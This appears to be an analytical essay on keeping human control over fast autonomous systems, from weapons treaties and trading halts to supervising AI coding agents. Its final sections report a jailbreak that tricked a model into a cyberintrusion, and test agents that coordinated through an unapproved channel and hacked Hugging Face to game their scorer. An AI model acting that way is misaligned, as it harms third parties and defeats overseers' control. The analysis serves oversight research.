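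They differ more on who has to be convinced. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid such uses until states have agreed to them. Wood leaves the judgement to the users and assumes that they act in good faith, on the grounds that no rules matter to people who act in bad faith. That goes too far, because inspections and penalties can make rules matter to people who would otherwise break them, and a commander acting in good faith can still be too optimistic about what the weapon will meet.

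The disagreement is also partly about what people are supposed to control. Wood asks whether they control the weapon, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the weapon's behaviour responds to what matters. The thermostat's owner controlled it, but that did not help the colleague. Wood's question may be more useful for assigning blame, but preventing the harm requires an answer to the other question.

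### American policy

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The United States uses this wording instead of "meaningful human control." Hepworth and colleagues cite the 2023 revision for the most common definition of an autonomous weapon, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

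According to Wood, the revised directive requires such weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on their status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are useful, but "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. People can exercise judgement before launch, so the gun could meet the standard, and so could the loitering weapon in suitable conditions. The directive is about weapons, so it is largely irrelevant to software that only recommends targets.

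Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the 2012 version provided much of what meaningful human control requires. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. But it let senior officials override this policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini concluded that the same weapon, unchanged, might fail an American review one year and pass it later, and that countries reviewing their own weapons could each apply a different standard.

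### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to work out elements of an instrument on these weapons without deciding its legal form in advance, according to the group's chair in a UN (2026) transcript.

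In these talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" has replaced "meaningful human control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political, according to Wood. The change did not settle the dispute about when people should exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether the new phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target.

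The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, kept the new phrase. It would have prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians and directed states not to make or acquire weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. An earlier draft, quoted by Wood, also required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

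The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The experts also removed references to design, development and ethical considerations, and narrowed the text from international law to humanitarian law.

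The first of these cuts matters most for the meaning of control. A commander who cannot predict how a loitering weapon will behave can hardly exercise control in advance, even on Wood's permissive account. The final text still requires control, but it gives governments less guidance on what people must know to have it. Turkey narrowed the meaning of control further, saying, according to a UN transcript, that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

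In November the treaty's parties held a review conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference's president said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

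The experts will now spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol among the options (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties had never before agreed to work out an instrument, but the one they finish in 2028 could be non-binding.

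### Supporters and opponents of a treaty

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Before the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting these weapons to targets that are military by nature. This would allow attacks on a tank but not on an ordinary house that soldiers are using.

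These rules would allow the warship's gun. The loitering weapon attacks military radars, which are also permitted targets, but its crew would probably not meet the ICRC's requirement for supervision and a chance to intervene. The rules might not cover the operator's strikes on militants at all. The ICRC would forbid an autonomous weapon to attack people, and his computer proposes people as targets, but he formally makes the decision himself.

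The United States and Russia, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient. This is reasonable on some questions, since an attack that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, whatever machine carries it out. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law places duties on people and states, and that it may be unclear whom to hold responsible when a machine has selected the target. Existing law also does not specify how long a weapon may search unsupervised, which is the deciding question for the loitering weapon.

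Counts of the states that want a treaty vary. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The ICRC cited 163 states that had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. That number may be the largest because a vote there commits a government to very little.

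A majority cannot impose a treaty under the consensus rule. The countries in the majority could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But countries that object to binding rules could refuse to join, and they include leading developers of these weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. This was a political statement that did not define human control or include any means of verification.

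The statement clearly excludes a computer that launches missiles by itself, but it does not address a president who has a few minutes to decide and only a computer's assessment to go on. Such a president would decide in the same sense as the operator who approves fifty strikes. The requirement Amoroso and colleagues propose would also apply to the warning system, because leaders would have to be able to assess whether the reported missiles exist.

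### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has the most detailed official description of what an overseer needs, although the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The article covers high-risk systems, including many of those that employers use to screen job applicants and banks use to assess borrowers. The makers of these systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use.

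The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure. If a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

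If the operator with fifty recommendations were assessing loan applications, Article 14 would entitle him to a system he could interpret, a warning about automation bias and the power to refuse recommendations. But the article does not set a minimum time for each decision. Another provision requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, though a bank might disagree.

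Skitka's experiments give reason to doubt some of these measures, because neither a lesson about automation bias nor a second person helped her students notice what the computer had missed. Her students worked together, so the stricter requirement that two people confirm a match separately may work better.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them.

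## Command structures, advance limits and means of stopping

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but a fast system may do harm before anyone can stop it. People who want to control such a system therefore have to make most of their decisions before it starts.

Before operation, people can test a system, choose where to use it and limit what it may do. During operation, they can watch it, change its orders or stop it. Afterwards, they can study its records and write better orders, but they can seldom undo the harm, though exchanges did cancel some trades after the Flash Crash. A cap on unsold bottles involves all three stages. The factory owner chooses the number in advance, the cap stops the line while he is asleep, and he may change the number after the morning stock count.

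At UN talks in 2019, Australia described how it controls autonomous weapons. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, summarises the system in five stages, all of which come before the weapon acts: legal limits and design, testing and training, strategic guidance, the decision to deploy, and the decision to employ, which sets the permitted targets and operating parameters. Australia also requires a record of the decisions so that people can evaluate any use of force afterwards.

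### Delegating authority

Armed forces are used to this problem, because no commander can approve everything a soldier does. The commander's intent lets subordinates adapt when the plan fails, and rules of engagement specify when they may use force and how much. In air defence, a commander can also announce a weapons control status:

- *Weapons hold*: crews fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
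- *Weapons tight*: crews fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: crews fire at any target they have not identified as friendly.

Crews may fire on an aircraft that nobody can identify under weapons free, but not under weapons tight. The commander therefore chooses whether unsure crews risk shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting a hostile one through, without having to judge each aircraft. The order takes a few seconds to give and can apply to hundreds of crews at once. It does not prevent errors caused by confident misidentifications, such as those Patriot made in 2003.

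Commanders can also limit where and for how long a system operates, what kinds of target it may attack, and how many times it may fire. The system can check most of these limits with a position fix, a clock and a counter. The limit on target type is harder to enforce, because the system has to recognise the target and may misidentify it.

Devitt expects orders for autonomous systems to spell out many more options than orders for people, which leave room to interpret them and get the job done. But detailed orders can also be dangerous. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. Soldiers can abandon such a plan when they see it failing, but a machine will do so only if someone has told it when to.

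### An engagement by Aegis

Aegis is an American ship-defence system that connects radar, computers and missile launchers. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how crews write rules, known as doctrine, for different kinds of threat. A rule can refer to an object's speed, height, direction and distance, and it sets how much the computer does. In three of Aegis's four modes, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that fits the rule unless someone stops it.

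An engagement in Auto-Special might go like this, with invented figures:

1. Before the ship enters a strait, the captain approves a rule for objects that fly below 50 metres, travel faster than 250 metres a second, head for the ship and send no friendly identification. The rule stays off until the captain orders it on.
2. After a warning of an attack, the captain activates the rule. The crew also turn a separate switch that has until then blocked every launch.
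3. The radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it will arrive in about 83 seconds.
4. Five seconds later, the computer has a steady track, finds that it fits the rule and displays the coming engagement.
5. The ship aims to hit the missile 15 kilometres out, to leave time for another attempt. If its interceptor averages 900 metres a second, it has to launch about 17 seconds after detection. An officer therefore has about 12 seconds to veto the launch.
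6. The interceptor flies for another 17 seconds before it reaches the missile.

Once missiles are in flight, whether an officer's veto applies to them depends on which order the officer gives. American air-defence doctrine distinguishes "cease engagement", which lets them continue, from "hold fire", an emergency order to keep them from hitting anything if that is technically possible.

Twelve seconds may be enough for an officer who already knows that a friendly aircraft is nearby, but not for one who has to find out. The captain exercised more control by choosing the rule and when to activate it. A narrow rule can also be safer than leaving the decision to a frightened crew. USS Vincennes was an Aegis ship, but its captain made the decision to fire when it shot down an airliner. The airliner was climbing, so a rule for objects skimming the waves would not have covered it.

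Smaller systems use the same arrangement but give operators less time. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend a ship at close range. Operators set minimum and maximum values for things like speed and angle of approach, supervise the gun as it works, and can physically disable it. The gun will also destroy a friendly object that fits those values. In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it, after an officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft was clear. Both crew members ejected and survived.

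### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" beforehand for systems that nobody will be able to supervise. These include machines that are too numerous or too fast to follow, and machines so slow that nobody can stay attentive, such as an underwater drone crossing an ocean at a few knots.

In her method, a team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts runs the system in simulation at a different speed. They slow down a cyber defence system until people can work through each decision, or speed up a long surveillance voyage until people can follow it in one sitting. The team then writes a directive setting out what the system may do. It would cover the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each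 function. It would also cover legal obligations, safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep.

Devitt divides each traditional task of command between people, who prepare beforehand, and the machine, which acts in the field. To assess a situation, for example, the team prepares scenarios, and the machine later compares its sensor readings with them. A directive is most likely to fail at this step, because the machine can compare its surroundings only with scenarios the team anticipated.

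Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. She acknowledges extensive evidence that these directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and conversations between doctors and patients rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be limited to a few functions and will not change its mind about the agreement.

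That is only partly reassuring. A doctor who finds that a directive does not fit the case can ask the family, but a machine that never departs from its directive will follow it anyway. Unlike a patient, the military can test the same directive in thousands of simulated missions and correct it after each real one. But the corrections are only as good as the simulation, and Schraagen warns that drones tested with AI in peacetime may not cope with war.

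Devitt claims that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, a directive should set out the justification. She does not endorse any particular weapon. The directive should also record what the commander knew, because someone who signs on partial information has not made a free decision. That record would make it easier to trace blame to any staff who withheld information.

### Enforcing limits while the system runs

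A written limit works only if something enforces it, as Knight Capital discovered with its $2 million limit. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, Burak Oktenli wants software to enforce a commander's limits during the operation.

He worries that a machine will finish an action before a reviewer looks at it, that steps which each seem harmless will add up to serious harm, and that an enemy will persuade an AI system that a forbidden task is allowed. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations.

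Oktenli would put a separate mechanism between the AI system and its actions, preferably one anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would have to wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. The authorisation required would depend on the target. A drone could reposition itself freely but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. For each proposed action, the system would act, refer the action to a person, hold or abort.

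Keeping the check outside the AI makes sense because an argument that fools a language model has no effect on a clock or a counter. But false information can still make an external check apply the wrong rule. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, as in Minab, the check will apply the rule for naval bases.

Aborting by default keeps a machine from acting faster than its overseer can follow, but it also lets an enemy prevent every strike that needs approval by jamming the radio. That drawback is acceptable for most attacks, but for a ship with a missile 80 seconds away, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

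Oktenli's remedies are weakest against steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together. A rule for sensitive targets can catch a dangerous last step, but if the harm comes from the total, somebody has to decide which totals to track. He sets out requirements that a program office could impose, but reports no trials of a system that meets them.

### Limits for a patrol drone

Suppose a drone guards a fuel depot against small enemy drones at night. It can fire by itself within limits its commander set. At two in the morning a river floods, and the rescue service sends ten small drones to look for survivors. They fly low over the depot and do not transmit the army's identification signal. The table shows how the limits perform.

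| Limit | The commander's setting | Effect during the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay within 2 km of the depot and never fire over the village | Protects rescue drones over the village, but not over the depot |
| Duration | Patrol from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Protects nothing until 4 a.m. |
| Target type | Fire only at small drones below 200 m that send no friendly signal | Fails, because the rescue drones fit the description |
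| Number | Fire at two targets, then wait for approval | Saves at least eight of the ten |
| Lost contact | Stop firing after 30 seconds without a radio link | Has no effect while the link works |

The limit on target type, which took the most thought, fails completely. The limit on number helps the most, although the commander did not have rescue drones in mind when he chose it. It does not save the first two rescue drones, but after that the armed drone has to request approval, and the duty officer can look at the camera picture. If the rescue service had known whom to telephone, she could have ordered the armed drone to hold fire when the flood began and prevented those two losses too.

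The limit on number also has a drawback. If the third aircraft is an enemy, the depot is undefended until the officer answers, and an enemy who knows about the limit can send two cheap decoys first. The commander could instead write an order closer to "weapons tight", so that the drone fires only at aircraft that show signs of attacking. This would probably spare the rescue drones but let some attackers get too close.

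Physical limits apply even if all the software fails. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has 40 minutes of battery left can get at most 40 kilometres away in still air, and one with four interceptors can shoot down at most four aircraft.

### Rate limits, caps and halts

Financial firms use limits like these every day. A rate limit restricts how many actions a system may take in a given time, which reduces the harm it can do before somebody notices. A limit of 50 trades a second would have held Knight's router to 135,000 trades in 45 minutes, about 3% of the number it actually made. If losses had fallen in proportion, Knight would have lost about $16 million instead of over $460 million. But a limit that low would probably have blocked much of Knight's legitimate business on a busy day.

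A loss cap stops a system after it has lost a certain amount, so nobody has to understand the fault first. But if the cap acts slowly, losses will exceed it. At Knight's average loss of about $10 million a minute, a cap that took ten seconds to act would have been exceeded by about $1.7 million, and one that took five minutes by about $51 million.

Staged release limits how many machines a new fault can reach. A firm installs new software on a few machines, watches them, and then installs it on the rest. The trial has to be long enough to show the fault. If the trial covers 1,000 actions an hour and the fault affects one in 10,000, the fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first hour, and the trial must run for about 30 hours to raise that to 95%. Knight also installed its code in stages, but nobody checked that every server had received it.

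Pre-trade checks examine an order before it reaches the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that customers cannot switch them off. The rule was already in force when Knight's controls failed in 2012, so a legal duty to have limits does not ensure that they work.

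Citigroup's controls partly stopped a mistaken order in May 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the controls blocked $255 billion of the order outright, without relying on the trader to notice the mistake. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled it. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings, but they did not stop the order because the trader could dismiss the window without reading them all.

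Trading halts can apply to a whole market or a single share. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced price bands. For most large shares, the bands lie 5% above and below the recent average price for most of the day. If trading cannot get back inside the band within 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015 the exchanges paused trading in this way nearly 1,300 times. Many funds that hold baskets of shares fell much further than the shares themselves, partly because traders could not tell what the paused shares were worth.

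People may also react to a halt before it happens. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if an index of large companies moved by 7%. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Traders probably hurried to sell while they still could, so the rule probably helped cause the fall it was meant to contain.

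### When a stop works

A means of stopping is useful only under three conditions:

1. Something measurable shows that it is time to stop.
2. The stop takes effect before the harm is done.
3. A safe state exists, in which the stopped system does no further harm.

The cap on unsold bottles meets all three conditions because bottles are easy to count, they accumulate slowly, and stopping the production line hurts no one. In Minab, people had plenty of time and could safely call off the strike, but no count or alarm indicated that the record was wrong. Sub-second crashes in share prices are measurable, and pausing trading is usually safe, but a person is too slow to order the pause.

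Designers can easily assume that a system will always have a safe state and a safe way to reach it. Most factory machines have an emergency stop that cuts the power, but a crane that lifts scrap iron with an electromagnet will drop its load if it loses power and has no backup supply. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It braked, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The roadside is normally a safe place for a faulty car, but driving there was dangerous with a person underneath.

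When an autopilot switches off in flight, the crew must take over, so stopping the automation does not by itself make the aircraft safe. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The pilots did not understand what was happening and stalled the aircraft. It hit the water less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

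If a ship's automatic defence begins to fire at the wrong objects during a missile attack, an officer can stop the gun, but this leaves the ship less protected from the incoming missiles. It may be safer to let the faulty gun continue.

Systems without a safe state need a fallback. An aircraft can have simpler controls for the crew to take over, and a ship can sail with another that can cover it. These arrangements take time to prepare, so they have to be in place before the system starts. Without a fallback, an aircraft's system may be impossible to stop safely after take-off.

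### The drone-boat accident

On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was preparing to test robot boats in a harbour in California. A support boat was towing one of them out to sea when the robot boat sped up, passed the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

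Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes. The crews were supposed to keep the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the software's lock. Once the software was on, one of its rules required the boat to stay 80 metres away from all other objects.

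The robot boat was tied to a towboat at the time. It presumably tried to move away but could not, because it pulled the towboat along with it. The rule is a sensible limit for open water, but it was probably not written with towing in mind. The robot boat sped up, slowed down and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. It then turned towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear, and the captain of another towboat moved his own vessel between them. The episode lasted three minutes.

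Hehir (2026) calls the boat a "rogue drone" in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, which argues for strict limits on such systems. "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests disobedience, since the boat appears to have followed both the operator's mistaken message and its own distance rule, at least until it turned back.

Three minutes would have been plenty of time to shut off the engine with a switch. The captain of the towboat quickly saw that something was wrong and didn't need to diagnose the problem to want the engine off, but he had no way to take control, so the first three terms of the timing condition did not matter. The operator on the dock could send commands to the boat but had not meant to send that one.

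Afterwards the Navy's contractors or staff fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. A single mistaken message can no longer start a boat, and people nearby can recognize danger earlier. Both changes are sensible, but neither lets a towboat captain stop a boat that has already started.

A collision in July showed that stopping can also be dangerous. A robot boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another robot boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The Maritime Executive adds that the moving boat appeared to continue on course. A stationary boat is safe only if the others avoid it, so the Navy needed a way to stop or redirect every boat in the area.

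### Who may raise a limit

A system that reaches a limit can stop, request permission to continue, or continue under rules set for that case. If it requests permission, someone must have the authority to decide, and that person should not be the one with the most to gain from approval. This is one reason Rule 15c3-5 gives the broker control of the checks. The Citigroup trader, by contrast, could dismiss the warnings about his own order.

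Military limits also raise the question of who may extend them. If a drone uses up its permitted engagements while soldiers nearby are under attack, their commander knows the most about their danger but may know little about the civilians a few streets away. A higher headquarters may know more about the wider situation but take too long to answer. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should understand the directive for every system under his command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. That commander could then decide in advance how far a junior officer may extend a limit.

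Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For the drone at the fuel depot, the commander might name a duty officer and a deputy, let either approve two more engagements, and have the permission expire after ten minutes. Without an expiry, a permission given in an emergency can easily become the normal setting.

Tighter limits produce more requests for approval. If a force has 40 drones and each reaches a limit every two hours, an officer will receive 20 requests an hour. At three minutes each, answering them takes the whole hour. With 80 drones, she has to either let requests queue or rush her approvals, which is the problem the limits were supposed to avoid. A commander who writes limits for a large force therefore has to consider how many people are available to answer requests.

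### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to have many more such machines. On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), the command is meant to build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them to the whole military.

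The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for the department to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and for the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent writes that creating the command requires authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review says that the president can create it under existing law, but that its planned powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. The start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass, Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

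The main change is in who develops and buys the machines. According to Breaking Defense, the office preparing the command already ranks behind only the defence secretary and his deputy in decisions about acquiring unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* also requires the office to coordinate communications standards and interface design with other parts of the department.

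Those standards could improve control. A single office could require every drone to display its mode in the same way and obey the same stop command, so that a towboat captain could halt any boat he was towing. Devitt also wants standard interfaces, partly because they would reduce the training commanders need. But a shared stop command would have to be well protected, because an enemy who obtained it could halt the whole fleet.

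The plan appears not to change who has authority over operations. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, reads Hegseth's original memo to mean that the new command will support regional commands such as Central Command. A regional commander would presumably still choose the rules of engagement and the limits for each mission, and Directive 3000.09 would still require appropriate human judgement. The mission statement quoted in the November memo covers building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply and delivering combat power, but does not mention limits or supervision.

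Faster adaptation could make the limits harder to track. Hegseth wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. A unit that can change a drone's software in a few days may be able to change its permitted targets just as quickly, long before anyone has tested the new rule. Somebody outside the unit would then need the authority to refuse the change and enough staff to examine it.

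## Supervising software agents, with and without AI supervisors

Software companies already have to supervise systems that make changes faster than anyone can examine them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A chatbot can suggest a correction to a program, whereas an agent can edit the files, run the tests and install the new version. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

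A group of agents can be too fast, too busy and too complex for a person to follow, all at once. If a programmer runs ten agents and each acts every ten seconds, together they take 3,600 actions an hour. Any one agent could delete a database before she finishes reading the command. If the agents also pass work to one another and change shared files, she could read every command and still not know what the group is doing.

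### What users approve

Claude Code used to ask by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so users could approve that many even if they were paying close attention. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people notice a harmful command.

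The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that examines each action before it happens, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

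Anthropic sells the agent and published the study to explain why it was replacing human approval with the classifier. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they did not risk losing their own files. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. These are good reasons to want an independent study, but they probably don't account for a gap as large as 13.6% to 89%.

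People seem to review bigger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users must reject safe plans because they prefer another approach, but they have still read the plans they reject.

Many users had stopped approving actions before Anthropic changed the default, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The old default kept the user in the loop for each command, whereas the new one puts her on the loop if she watches the session and out of it if she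 doesn't.

### Interruptions and unattended work

Users approve fewer actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be right, but the higher rate does not show that experienced users notice more mistakes, because someone who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing and so has less need to interrupt.

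The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Agents have since taken on longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Task length here means the time a person would need, so it doesn't show how long the agents ran. OpenAI's figures come with a warning that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

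Software agents get less human supervision on harder tasks. When other companies used Anthropic's models through its programming interface, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled, about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data because of its privacy rules.

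### Three months of reviewing

Overseers can also review an AI system's work afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that the 159 students on a statistics course used for their exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. Together they read at least 40 conversations a week, or about a quarter of the total if each student had one a week.

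A researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings, and the team held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the task. But they called it "boring" and "tedious", felt cut off from the students, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality before exposing students to any changes. The tutors were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

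In week nine, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions and added five features to the tutors' software. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could share interesting ones. In the questionnaires, their sense of mastery rose in all but one case, where it stayed the same, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot give overseers a sense of impact if nothing connects their interventions to the system's behaviour.

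The study had no comparison group, and it measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many faults they found. A filter that lets tutors pick the most stimulating conversations makes the job more bearable, but it could leave faults in the dull ones unnoticed for the whole semester.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems, some of which were probably impossible to solve in the permitted way. The research nonprofit METR (2026), which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports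 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Unlike the bottle factory's program or Knight's router, these agents disobeyed their instructions, which restricted how they could solve the problems. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope. They carried it out mostly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could trick it. Obedient agents, however many and however fast, would have left the impossible problems unsolved.

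OpenAI had some part in shaping those aims. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training may have inadvertently reinforced such behaviour, because it had sometimes rewarded agents after they used unintended methods. To that extent, the agents resemble the magic in Wiener's tales, which takes wishes literally.

Nobody could have followed everything the agents did. METR worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even if each record had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 34 working years to finish.

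OpenAI's staff could notice that something was wrong without reading everything, though. A monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen unauthorised behaviour a month earlier. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, long enough for someone to stop it if they had known about it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

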